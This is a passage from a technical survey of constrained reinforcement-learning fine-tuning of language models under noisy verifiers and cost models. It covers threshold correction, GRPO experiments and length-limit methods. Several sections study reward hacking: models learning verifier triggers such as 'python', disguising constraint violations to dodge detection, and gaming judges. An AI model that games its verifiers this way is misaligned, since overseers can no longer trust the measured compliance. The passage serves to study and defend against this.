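| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | True limit enforced |
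|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 5.0% |
| 0% | 80% | 6.3% |
| 2% | 80% | 3.8% |
| 2% | 40% | 7.9% |
| 6% | 80% | cannot be met |

A verifier's false alarms count toward the permitted violation rate, while the violations it misses do not. When 5% of outputs violate the constraint and the verifier wrongly flags 2% of compliant outputs, the two errors cancel if it detects 62% of violations.

The errors also weaken the penalty. A linear penalty of $\lambda$ per flag averages $\lambda a + \lambda(s-a)p$, so its effective coefficient on true violations is $\lambda(s-a)$. In the earlier two-answer example, a coefficient of 0.72 gave a violation rate of 1%. With 40% detection and 2% false alarms, the developer would need a coefficient of about 1.9 to get the same rate. The coefficient of a hinge penalty likewise has to exceed the true constraint's multiplier divided by $s-a$.

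With 6% false alarms, the measured rate stays at least one percentage point over the limit even if the model never violates the constraint. Dual ascent therefore raises the multiplier every round, without bound. A fixed hinge penalty also stays on, but its coefficient doesn't grow, so it acts as a linear penalty. In the two-answer example with 80% detection, a coefficient of 2 would give a true violation rate of about 5 in a million, though the training log would still show the constraint as violated.

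As the multiplier grows, the penalty eventually outweighs the reward. If the verifier's false alarms are random, they add gradient noise in proportion to the multiplier. If particular content triggers them, such as the word "lock", the model can reduce them by avoiding harmless subjects, and it may then meet the measured limit by becoming less helpful. Capping the multiplier limits both effects.

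Group normalization magnifies individual errors. When eight compliant responses earn the same reward and the verifier flags one of them, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, just as a real violation would. With 2% false alarms, this happens in about 14% of fully compliant groups of eight. At that rate, if only 1% of responses violate the constraint and the verifier detects 80% of them, about 71% of all flags are false alarms. If all eight responses violate the constraint and the verifier misses one, the missed violation gets an advantage of +2.65. Girgis and colleagues normalize the cost separately, which multiplies these values by the constraint's weight, so a small weight limits the damage from a false alarm.

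### Correcting the threshold

A developer who knows the verifier's detection rate $s$ and false alarm rate $a$ can compare the measured violation rate with $a + (s-a)\,d$ instead of the true limit $d$. For a true limit of 5% and a 2% false alarm rate, the corrected threshold is 5.9% with 80% detection and 3.9% with 40% detection. With 80% detection and 6% false alarms, it is 9.7%. The model can then meet the constraint again, which was impossible with a 5% threshold because the measured rate could not fall below 6%.

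The error rates have to come from a sample with trustworthy labels. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimated them for models that judge mathematical answers. They set aside 20% of the GSM8K training problems and altered numbers in half of the correct answers, which gave 747 correct and 747 incorrect ones. They prove that, to estimate $s-a$ within a relative error of $\delta$ with probability $1-\eta$, it is enough to have

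$$\frac{2}{\delta^2 (s-a)^2}\,\ln\frac{4}{\eta}$$

examples of each kind. For the two judges they tested on mathematics, their sample guaranteed relative errors of at most 18.4% and 23.5% with 95% confidence.

For a constraint, errors in the estimated false-alarm rate matter much more than errors in the estimated detection rate. In the example with 80% detection and 2% false alarms, overestimating the false-alarm rate by one percentage point loosens the true limit by about 1.2 points, while overestimating the detection rate by the same amount loosens it by only 0.06 points. With 747 labeled compliant responses, a 2% false-alarm rate can be estimated to within about one point. That precision is coarse for a 5% limit and useless for a 0.1% limit. Estimating the rate to within 0.05 points would take about 300,000 such responses.

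Group normalization cancels a correction to the reward but not a correction to the threshold, which the algorithm applies outside the advantage formula. El Mansouri and colleagues correct the rewards by subtracting one constant and dividing by another, which normalization would cancel, so they have to correct the standard deviation as well. In one test with artificial errors, a small Qwen model solved 75.7% of problems without correction, 75.4% with only the rewards corrected, and 77.9% with both corrected. It solved 78.4% when the rewards had no errors.

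The correction fails when the labeled sample does not resemble the model's own responses. For example, answers with altered numbers may be easier or harder to catch than the model's own mistakes. The error rates can also change as the model changes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes a verifier whose detection of wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the models producing the answers became stronger. With 68% detection and a 2% false-alarm rate, a developer who wanted to limit true violations to 5% would set the threshold to 5.3%. If detection fell to 17% and the false-alarm rate stayed the same, that threshold would allow a true violation rate of 22%. The comparison was between different models, not stages of one training run, so the size of the drift during training is uncertain.

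The same verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% on the easiest. A single correction based on the average error rate would therefore be wrong for both groups, which matters when the limit applies to each prompt. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training.

### Random errors in task rewards

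Most experiments on verifier errors concern task reward, where the verifier decides whether an answer is correct. A "false positive" there is an incorrect answer that earns reward, which corresponds to a missed violation. A "false negative" is a correct answer that earns nothing, which corresponds to a false alarm. Several papers summarize the two rates with Youden's index, $J$, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is $s - a$ in the notation used here.

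Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger cause accuracy to plateau or collapse. Their evidence comes from a narrow range of models, because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, provide both a theory and an experiment for random errors. In their idealized version of GRPO, the probability $p$ of an incorrect answer changes at the rate

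$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\sigma(p)$ the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards zero, however small $J$ is. If $J$ is negative, the model unlearns the task.

A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters was trained on 10,239 Python programming problems, with programs sampled in groups of eight and no KL penalty. Tests checked each program, and some of the results were then reversed at random. The table gives average accuracy over five runs on 594 other problems.

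| Incorrect programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | $J$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The change of direction near $J=0$ is clear. The runs lasted only 1,410 steps, so they do not show whether the noisy runs would eventually catch up with the clean one.

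At $J = 0.3$, accepting incorrect programs did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Rad and colleagues say this supports their theory of late training, but that theory predicts faster progress when the verifier never rejects a correct program. Their formula does explain the result early in training, when most answers are wrong. Accepting 70% of those wrong answers makes the rewards vary more, and normalization then shrinks the signal. If every problem started at the average accuracy of 12.8%, the initial signal in groups of eight would be about 25% stronger with false rejections than with false acceptances.

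Random verifier errors leave the highest-reward answer unchanged as long as $J$ is positive, so enough training can still find it. Rad and colleagues summarize this result as "rate, not fate". It does not carry over to constraints, because a constraint holds a measured rate at a particular level. Random errors change the true rate that corresponds to that level, and more training does not correct the change.

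Even for task reward, the result holds only without a KL penalty. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with a KL penalty, random verifier errors lower the accuracy at which their idealized training settles. In their experiments on GSM8K, which subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters reached 74.3% accuracy with perfect rewards. Accuracy fell to 69.4% when the verifier accepted 10% of incorrect answers and rejected 20% of correct ones, and to 48.4% when those rates were 40% and 50%. Correcting for the errors raised these accuracies to 71.2% and 56.3%.

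They also used existing reward models, estimating the error rates from the labeled sample. AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Correcting for these rates raised a Llama model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%. But if a developer required at least 95% correct answers according to this verifier, a model that never made a mistake would appear to be wrong 39% of the time and fail the constraint.

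### Errors that the model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random errors with errors that depend on the content of a response. They used a variant of GRPO to train two models for 500 steps on sums of decimal numbers, with four answers to each question. The verifier was a program with access to the right answers, and they added one kind of error at a time. The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 new questions.

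| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

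The models learned to avoid the format that the verifier wrongly rejected, so that error did little harm. They also learned to trigger the wrongful acceptances, and once nearly every answer earned reward, the reward gave them little more to learn from. Accuracy plateaued when the trigger was "Certainly", because correct reasoning could still follow the word. With "python", the models wrote imitation code followed by invented output and lost the ability to do the sums.

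To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues compared answers containing a trigger with the average answer before training. They then used three-word phrases as triggers. Answers containing "To the result" made up 12.1% of the total and were better than average, and training ended at an accuracy of 68%. "Reason step by" was about as common, but answers containing it were worse than average, and accuracy fell to 2% as the model repeated its instructions. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers but appeared in only 5.9% of all answers. The model did not learn to use it, and accuracy reached 89%.

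An error rate measured before training therefore does not predict the outcome. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted but led to worse results, especially for the OLMo model.

A trigger's reliability also mattered. The models did not exploit "python" when it worked only half the time, plausibly because correct answers eventually earned reward about 90% of the time.

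Using a perfect verifier in every tenth step mostly removed the plateaus, but preventing the collapse required using it in every second step. The models usually kept producing the trigger even then, though they learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

### Why a stronger penalty can fail to improve compliance

These experiments changed the reward for correctness, which creates a different incentive from a constraint. A model can earn the correctness reward without doing the task if the verifier wrongly accepts its response. Disguising a constraint violation only avoids a penalty, which the model could also avoid by complying, so the disguise increases the model's reward only if the violation earns more task reward than compliance.

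Adding a disguised version of the violating answer to the two-answer example shows the effect. The compliant answer earns 0.6 and both violating answers earn 1.0. The reference model gives the compliant answer 80% of the time, the open violation 19.9% and the disguised one 0.1%. The verifier always detects the open violation but never the disguised one. The table gives the violation rates of the best policy under a linear penalty for two KL weights $\beta$.

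| Coefficient | Measured, $\beta = 0.1$ | True, $\beta = 0.1$ | Measured, $\beta = 0.05$ | True, $\beta = 0.05$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.7% | 93.2% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| 0.40 | 18.9% | 24.1% | 5.0% | 79.9% |
| 0.72 | 0.9% | 7.3% | 0.01% | 78.8% |
| 2.00 | almost 0% | 6.4% | almost 0% | 78.8% |

A larger coefficient increases the advantage of the disguised violation over the open one. At the weaker KL weight, raising the coefficient from 0.40 to 2.00 removes nearly all measured violations but lowers the true violation rate by only about one percentage point. The KL penalty limits how far the model moves towards an answer that was originally rare.

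False alarms make this worse. If the verifier also flags a random 2% of compliant answers, a disguised violation has a lower expected penalty than a compliant answer. At a KL weight of 0.05, raising the penalty coefficient from 0.40 to 2.00 then increases the true violation rate from 82% to 89%, while the measured rate falls from 5.5% to 0.2%.

The penalty also changes the detection rate, although the verifier stays the same. At a KL weight of 0.1, the verifier detects 99.5% of violations with no penalty and 13% with a penalty coefficient of 0.72. A threshold correction based on the first figure would be badly wrong by the end of training, so the developer needs a new labeled sample from the penalized model.

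### Errors in verifiers that developers use

Experiments with deliberately added errors show what can happen, but not how often real verifiers go wrong. *Where the Verifier Fails* (E. Xin, 2026), an audit summarized by Gupta and Joshi, tested four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Depending on the configuration, the checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. Spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of one configuration's failures on formats it was supposed to handle.

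For a correctness constraint, these rejections would be false alarms. The rewrites were test cases, so the rates do not directly apply to a model's ordinary answers. They do show that changing a setting can change the effective limit. The audit also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more, a missed violation that a model could learn to exploit.

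Unlike rule-based checkers, language models that act as judges tend to err by accepting incorrect answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on one set of mathematics problems a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of the correct answers and accepted 33.6% of the incorrect ones. In another study, a model trained against a judge ended up writing only "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs.

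*From Accuracy to Robustness*, a 2025 study of verifiers for mathematics, shows why ordinary accuracy is a poor guide. It reports that inserting empty characters or garbled text easily fooled every verifier that generated a written judgment, including those specially trained for verification. Gupta and Joshi report that verifiers that classified answers directly were much more robust.

Developers can train a judge to resist known tricks. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, this reduced wrongful acceptances during training from an average of 655 to 42 over ten runs. But a new search still found tricks that worked between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

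### Learned cost models

Safety constraints usually rely on a cost model trained on human judgments. The cost model in Safe RLHF learns from comparisons, in which people pick the more harmful of two responses, and from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels, because $k$ responses to a prompt give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ labels. A harmless response may therefore get a positive cost, which marks it as unsafe, just because the others are safer. They report a counterexample with five responses and describe the flaw as structural.

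A simple calculation supports part of this argument. Suppose all five responses are safe, people have ranked them by harm, and every cost starts at zero. In the first training step, the comparisons push the most harmful response's cost up with a strength of 2, while its safe label pushes the cost down with a strength of 0.5. After this step, the two most harmful responses have positive costs.

Further training can remove the error, however, because costs of −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5 satisfy all the comparisons and all the labels. The error persists only if something prevents this fit, such as early stopping, a restriction on the size of the costs or a model that cannot separate the responses. The initial upward push also disappears if the labels are weighted as in the loss that Dai and colleagues published. That loss includes both labels with every comparison, so a response that appears in four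 comparisons has its label counted four times.

Pandit and colleagues' measurements are more persuasive than the structural argument. Their alternative cost model is a classifier trained on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe. They applied both cost models to 1,000 responses from a Safe RLHF model and asked experts to check the responses that each cost model passed.

| Cost model | Responses passed | Safe according to experts | Unsafe according to experts |
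|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, from Safe RLHF | 94 | 86 | 8 |
| Classifier | 786 | 714 | 72 |

The pairwise model passed only 86 of at least 714 safe responses, a false-alarm rate of at least 88%. Many of the test responses contained sensitive words, and the classifier had an advantage because it had been trained on the same kind of data. But the pairwise model also did badly on XSTest, an external set of 450 prompts that includes harmless questions with alarming words. Human judges rated 221 of the Safe RLHF model's answers to harmless prompts as appropriate, compared with 225 for the classifier and 18 for the pairwise model.

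In one example, the pairwise model gave a high harm score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Pandit and colleagues attribute the high score to the model's sensitivity to keywords. A penalty based on such scores can discourage the refusals it is meant to encourage.

The classifier has the opposite weakness. It passed 898 of 1,000 responses from the model trained with it, but experts judged 56 of those 898 unsafe. These missed violations alone make up 5.6% of all 1,000 responses. The agreement of about 92% that Pandit and colleagues report appears to be the share of passed responses that experts considered safe, so it does not measure how many safe responses the classifier flagged.

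Researchers still use pairwise cost models. Du and colleagues assume that harm judgments follow the same comparison model as in Safe RLHF. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on Safe RLHF's preference data and evaluated responses with learned cost and reward models. If the same cost model is used in training and testing, violations that it fails to detect will go undetected in both.

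### Limiting over-optimization and allowing for uncertain costs

Researchers studied a similar problem in reward models before they turned to cost models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) defines over-optimization as the stage at which a model's score from a learned reward model keeps rising while its human ratings start to fall. To avoid the expense of human ratings, Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and trained smaller reward models on its judgments.

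Ted Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to address this problem in 2023. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) explains their method and adapts it to a learned reward model. The developer first trains without a KL penalty and plots the learned reward against the gold score to find the learned reward at which the gold score stops improving. In a second run, the algorithm keeps the model close to its starting point while requiring the learned reward to reach that value. Because the reward is now the constrained quantity, the multiplier stops pushing it higher once it reaches the target.

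A developer could similarly find the rate of measured violations below which further reductions no longer lower the rate of true violations. In both cases, finding the stopping point requires a trustworthy evaluator. That point may also change with the model, the prompts or the training method, because the model can learn to exploit different verifier errors in a different run.

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, give a recent example of over-optimization against a reward computed by a simple program. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on legal questions and rewarded citations, legal vocabulary and length. The reward rose throughout training, while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. The model filled its 256-token limit, and the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. The experiment had no constraint and did not vary a penalty, but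 a separate count of complete answers would have revealed the failure.

Another approach, pessimism, optimizes the policy against an unfavorable reward model that is still plausible given the data. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) chooses the reward model adversarially, so that the policy gains less from high scores on responses unlike those in the data. For safety, the analogous method would use the plausible cost model that assigns the policy the highest cost.

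Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, generalize this idea by looking for the policy that does best under the worst objective in a specified set. They show that ordinary constrained reinforcement learning is a special case, in which the objectives differ only in their multipliers. Because the costs are fixed, that case does not protect against a faulty cost model unless the set is expanded to include other plausible costs. Their main convergence theorem assumes that the objective is strongly concave in the uncertain parameters, so it does not cover an ordinary Lagrangian, which is linear in the multipliers. They tested the corresponding algorithm on a language model safety task.

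Other recent methods address different weaknesses of Safe RLHF, but none of them corrects a cost model that gives harmful responses low costs. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists several of these methods, including RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs instead of their average, and SafeDPO, which replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the trade-off between reward and cost during generation.

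The measured-rate formula can give a pessimistic threshold for a 0/1 verifier. Suppose an audit places the detection rate between 60% and 80% and the false-alarm rate between 1% and 3%. Guaranteeing a true violation rate of at most 5% requires assuming the lowest value of each, which gives a measured threshold of 0.01 + 0.59 × 0.05, or 3.95%. If the actual rates are 80% and 3%, this threshold enforces a true limit of about 1.2%, much stricter than necessary. If the false-alarm rate is actually 4%, no model can meet the threshold, even one with no violations. The ranges also have to hold for the trained model, which may have learned a kind of violation that was absent from the audit.

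## Fine-tuning experiments with exactly measured constraints: length, format and accuracy

Language models read and write text in word fragments called tokens, which a program can count without error. When a trained model exceeds a length limit, the cause must therefore be the penalty, the optimizer, the sampling or the change from training prompts to new ones, rather than the verifier. Format checks are nearly as reliable. Checks of mathematical answers are somewhat less reliable, because even rule-based checkers reject some correct answers.

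Five studies trained models under exactly measured constraints. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and *LEASH* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) limit the average number of tokens while maximizing the share of correct answers. *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead minimizes length while keeping accuracy near that of the original model. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents PALU, a method that shortens the answers to a question only while the model solves that question at least 80% of the time. *ConstrainedSQL* (Chen, Pham and colleagues, 2025) trains models to write database queries that must meet five requirements at least 95% of the time.

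In the table, CRT stands for Constraint-Rectified Training, and the original model's accuracy is in parentheses. DeepSeek-1.5B is a small reasoning model, and DeepScaleR-1.5B is a further-trained version of it. The last column shows how many fixed coefficients each study tried with its own penalty.

| Method and model | Limit | In training | On test problems | On unfamiliar tasks | Fixed coefficients tried |
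|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LACONIC, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 2,000 tokens | met | 2,462 | 1,196 | 0 |
| LACONIC, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,000 tokens | met | 1,643 | not reported | 3 |
| LACONIC, DeepSeek-1.5B | 1,500 tokens | not reported | 2,914 | not reported | 0 |
| LACONIC, Qwen3-8B | 1,000 tokens | not reported | 1,096 | not reported | 0 |
| LEASH, DeepSeek-1.5B | 4,000 tokens | met, at about 2,000 | 5,873 | 3,064 | 1 |
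| LEASH, Qwen3-4B | 12,000 tokens | not reported | 14,428 | 5,541 | 1 |
| LEASH, Qwen3-4B | 8,000 tokens | not reported | 12,042 | 4,854 | 1 |
| CRT, DeepSeek-1.5B | accuracy near the original's | not reported | 85.4% (84.8%) | 52.4% (50.8%) | 0 |
| CRT, Qwen3-4B | accuracy near the original's | not reported | 86.6% (88.9%) | 51.2% (54.2%) | 0 |
| PALU, DeepSeek-1.5B | 80% accuracy on each question | not reported | 56.2% on average (48.6%) | not reported | 0 |
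| ConstrainedSQL, 3B and 7B | five rates of at least 95% | curves only | not reported | not reported | 0 |

None of the five papers reports repeating a training run with a different random seed. Several average over 10 to 32 answers per test question, which measures the finished model well but does not show how much a second training run would differ.

### Length limits that hold only in training

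LACONIC and LEASH use almost the same rule. If $L$ is the length of a response and $B$ the limit, the policy trains on the reward

$$r - \lambda \max\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\, 0\right),$$

while dual ascent raises or lowers $\lambda$ according to the average length of the batch. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a multiplier of 0.3, a response of 3,000 tokens loses 0.15.

Liu and colleagues trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They trained DeepScaleR-1.5B under four length limits between 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, and in each run the average response length during training fell below the limit and then stayed close to it. On four mathematics benchmarks, however, the finished models' average responses exceeded the limit by 23% for the limit of 2,000, 38% for 1,750, 41% for 1,500 and 64% for 1,000. Halving the limit from 2,000 to 1,000 tokens shortened the test responses by only a third.

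Part of this gap probably arises because responses were cut off at about 4,000 tokens in training, while the tests allowed 32,000. Suppose 95% of responses average 1,500 tokens and the other 5% would run to 20,000 if allowed. The training average is then 1,625 and the test average 2,425, with no change in the model. Something like this must have happened with DeepSeek-1.5B, which averaged 5,140 tokens on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. The token counts are exact in both cases, but the training counts include truncated responses.

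The cap cannot explain the result for LEASH, which allowed nearly the same maximum length in training and testing. Its DeepSeek-1.5B model exceeded a limit of 4,000 tokens by 47% on mathematics tests, although it averaged about 2,000 tokens at the end of training. The most likely reason is that the test problems were harder. Three of the four tests were recent competitions on which the model answers most questions incorrectly.

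The way LEASH clips its reward may have made this worse. It gives a correct answer 1 and an incorrect one −1, then clips the penalized reward to between −1 and 1. An incorrect answer already has the minimum reward, so the length penalty affects only correct answers, even though the length limit applies to all answers.

The slack during training also needs an explanation. The model had started at around 9,000 tokens per answer, but its answers did not grow longer again even though the multiplier was close to zero by about step 450. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) saw a plateau at the same level with a 7-billion-parameter model and a different penalty, which gives no reward to any response over 4,000 tokens. They attribute the plateau to easy prompts, on which every sampled answer is short and correct. When they discarded prompts whose 16 answers all earned the same reward, the model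 used more of its allowance. Li and colleagues had switched this filter off, so the same explanation may apply to LEASH.

Whether a model meets an average length limit also depends on the mix of prompts. The LACONIC model with a limit of 2,000 tokens averaged 1,556 on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, and 3,976 on AIME. The reported average gives AIME's 30 problems as much weight as any larger benchmark, so the same model could meet its limit under a different weighting.

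On unfamiliar tasks, the only convincing result is for the DeepSeek-1.5B model trained with LEASH. Its average on science and general knowledge questions fell from 8,521 tokens to 3,064, below the limit of 4,000. The other results are weaker evidence because responses were already short without a length penalty. LACONIC's model averaged 1,196 tokens on tests of general knowledge and logical reasoning, but ordinary GRPO without a length penalty averaged only 2,125. Qwen3-4B was under both of its LEASH limits on such tasks before training.

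### Why the penalty differs from the constraint

Both methods constrain an average, but they penalize the policy with a hinge on each response, which gives no credit for short answers. A linear penalty would match the constraint, but it would also reward the model for shortening answers that are already short enough.

Liu and colleagues tested the linear version. With a small Qwen mathematics model and a limit of 550 tokens, responses shrank to fewer than 10 tokens during training and accuracy fell from 40% to 8%. The model later recovered and finished at 37.2% accuracy and 576 tokens, about the same as with the hinge. On DeepScaleR-1.5B with a limit of 1,500 tokens, the damage lasted longer. The final model averaged 3,281 tokens, compared with 2,119 for the hinge, and was about one point less accurate. Dual ascent can apparently recover from a collapse, but a developer who stopped training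 during one would be left with an unusable model.

The hinge also causes problems when GRPO normalizes the mixed reward, as it does in both methods. *DRPO* (2025), a paper on efficient reasoning, gives an example in which adding a length penalty to a group's rewards lowers the advantage of a long correct answer from 1 to −0.17, so training makes that answer less likely.

LACONIC includes a theorem that bounds the reward lost by using the hinge. The theorem assumes an idealized version in which every policy step finds the exact maximum and every average is exact. If that process settles at a multiplier $\lambda^\sharp$, the resulting policy meets the limit, and its reward is below the best possible by at most $\lambda^\sharp$ times the average excess of the best feasible policy. For 0/1 rewards and a maximum length $L_{\max}$, Liu and colleagues cap the multiplier at $B/(L_{\max}-B)$, which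 limits the loss to $B/L_{\max}$. This bound is very loose. With a limit of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, it allows a loss of up to 50 percentage points of accuracy.

The theorem also assumes that average length changes continuously with the multiplier, never rises with it, and is within the limit when the multiplier is at its cap. The last assumption conflicts with the purpose of the cap, which is to make any correct answer, however long, score above an incorrect one. Suppose the limit is 1,000 tokens, half the questions need 3,000 tokens for a correct answer, and the other half need 500. At the cap, the ideal policy still answers every question correctly, so it averages 1,750 tokens. The cap therefore gives accuracy priority over the limit, which a developer may want but which is a different problem from the one stated.

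### Accuracy relative to a reference model

Wu and colleagues avoid multipliers. At each step, their algorithm compares the current model's accuracy on a batch with that of the frozen original. If accuracy has fallen by more than a tolerance, the step trains for accuracy. Otherwise, it trains for shorter answers. A second stage then maximizes accuracy while holding length near the level reached in the first. The developer doesn't have to guess an achievable accuracy in advance.

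Wu and colleagues trained on GSM8K and MATH and tested on held-out problems from both, as well as on four other mathematics benchmarks. With DeepSeek-1.5B, accuracy on GSM8K and MATH rose slightly while length fell from 3,428 tokens to 2,499. Average accuracy on the other four benchmarks also rose, though AIME accuracy fell from 30.4% to 28.5%. Qwen3-4B's answers became 45% shorter over all six benchmarks, but its accuracy fell on every one, by 2.8 points on average. Wu and colleagues do not report the tolerance, so we cannot tell whether this loss broke the constraint.

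Accuracy on individual problems changed even where average accuracy was maintained. Among the GSM8K problems on which DeepSeek-1.5B's answers became shorter, accuracy fell on 20% and rose on 24%. Some of these changes are due to chance, since accuracy on each problem was measured from 16 answers, but a constraint on average accuracy permits losses on individual problems.

The batch comparison is noisy as well. At an accuracy of 85%, with 128 prompts and 16 answers per prompt from each model, the measured difference has a standard error of up to 1.1 percentage points. If the tolerance is small, this noise will sometimes cause the algorithm to shorten answers when it should be restoring accuracy.

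The algorithm also computes something different from the stated objective. It standardizes each length by the mean and standard deviation of the current model's answers to the same prompt, then maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The standardized lengths average zero for every model, however long its answers are. The final measure can therefore favor shorter answers to the same prompt, but its average barely changes when the model as a whole becomes more concise. Wu and colleagues freeze the mean and standard deviation in the second stage, which removes the problem there.

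### PALU's shortcuts

Gao and colleagues start from a Lagrangian for minimizing each question's token budget while keeping the pass rate at or above 80%. During training, generation stops when a response uses up its question's budget. They replace the usual updates with three shortcuts, each of which gives up something the theory relies on.

The algorithm judges a question by the answers from the previous pass through the data, about 375 parameter updates earlier in the main experiment. This saves computation, but it means the check tests an earlier version of the model. Gao and colleagues call the estimate conservative because models usually improve during training. But the earlier answers were generated under a larger budget, which biases the estimate upward. With eight answers per question, a measured pass rate of 80% requires at least seven correct answers. A question that the model solves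 80% of the time passes that check only half the time, and one that it solves 60% of the time still passes 11% of the time.

This rule acts as a multiplier with two settings. A question's budget shrinks if the question passes the check and returns to the maximum of 16,000 tokens if it fails. Unlike dual ascent, the rule keeps no running total of past violations, so it loses the bound on the average violation. It also cannot settle on a multiplier that balances length against accuracy.

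Each cut to the length budget equals the distance from the longest correct answer to a chosen quantile of the correct lengths, which was the median in the main experiment. This cut is no longer a gradient step on the Lagrangian, so convergence results for gradient methods do not apply. If the budget equals the longest correct length, a cut to the median excludes about half of the correct answers, and a pass rate of 80% can drop to about 40% until the model adapts. The budget may then jump back to its maximum and start shrinking again. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method breaks down when all correct answers have the same length.

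After training with PALU on 12,000 mathematics problems, DeepSeek-1.5B averaged 3,537 tokens on five benchmarks, down from 10,280, and its accuracy rose from 48.6% to 56.2%. It is unclear how much of the accuracy gain is due to PALU, because the main comparison does not include a run with the same training but without shrinking budgets.

Average accuracy was above 80% on only two of the five benchmarks, and was 40% on AIME. The threshold works more as a condition for shortening than as a limit on the finished model. Questions that the model can't solve reliably keep the full budget. The budgets apply only during training, so they don't cap the delivered model's answers. Gao and colleagues don't claim that the short answers carry over to unfamiliar domains.

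### Five requirements for database queries

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on 5,000 complex questions, each with a reference SQL query. The reward is 1 if the model's query returns the right result. Five 0/1 constraints, each enforced by its own multiplier, must each hold in at least 95% of responses: the response has the required format, the query runs, the response exceeds a minimum length of 300, the final answer makes up 25% to 75% of the response, and the query makes up enough of the answer.

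Correct queries always run, so the requirement that queries run mostly affects incorrect ones. If 62% of queries are correct, about 87% of the incorrect ones must also run for 95% of all queries to run.

Their theorem bounds the duality gap by

$$(\beta + M + M\,\lVert\lambda\rVert_1)\,\nu.$$

Here $\beta$ is the KL weight, $M$ bounds the reward and the constraint values, and $\lVert\lambda\rVert_1$ is the sum of the multipliers for a slightly tighter problem. The theorem assumes that the reward and constraint values are bounded. It also assumes that for every policy and every prompt, some setting of the network's parameters comes within $\nu$ of that policy, both in its output probabilities and in its KL divergence from the reference model. Finally, some setting must satisfy every constraint by a margin of more than $M\nu$.

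With 0/1 signals, $M$ is 1, and a 95% requirement can be exceeded by at most 0.05. The error $\nu$ must therefore be under 0.05, so the network must be able to reproduce the probability of any set of responses, under any policy, to within 2.5 percentage points. If $\nu$ were 0.01 and the multipliers added up to 5, the gap could be about six percentage points of accuracy. Like the other duality results, this bound applies to optimal values, not to the last iterate.

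Accuracy improved over Chen and colleagues' rerun of the main baseline, SQL-R1, which uses hand-designed rewards. On the test set of Spider, a standard benchmark, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 86.7%, compared with 83.2% for SQL-R1 in the rerun and 86.1% in its original paper. On the harder BIRD benchmark, the model scored 61.9%, compared with 60.9% for SQL-R1 in the rerun and 63.1% in the original paper. SQL-R1's rerun and published scores differ by as much as most of the improvements.

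The paper's only results for the constraints themselves are training curves, which rise and level off. It doesn't report how often the models violated the constraints on the benchmarks, even though a program could have counted these violations exactly.

### How hard the studies tried with fixed coefficients

Four of these papers criticize fixed penalties or hand-set weights as hard to tune, but none put much effort into tuning a fixed version of its own penalty. Liu and colleagues came closest, trying three coefficients at a limit of 1,000 tokens.

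| DeepScaleR-1.5B, limit of 1,000 | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 3,484 | 48.4% |
| Fixed at 0.001 | 3,396 | 46.8% |
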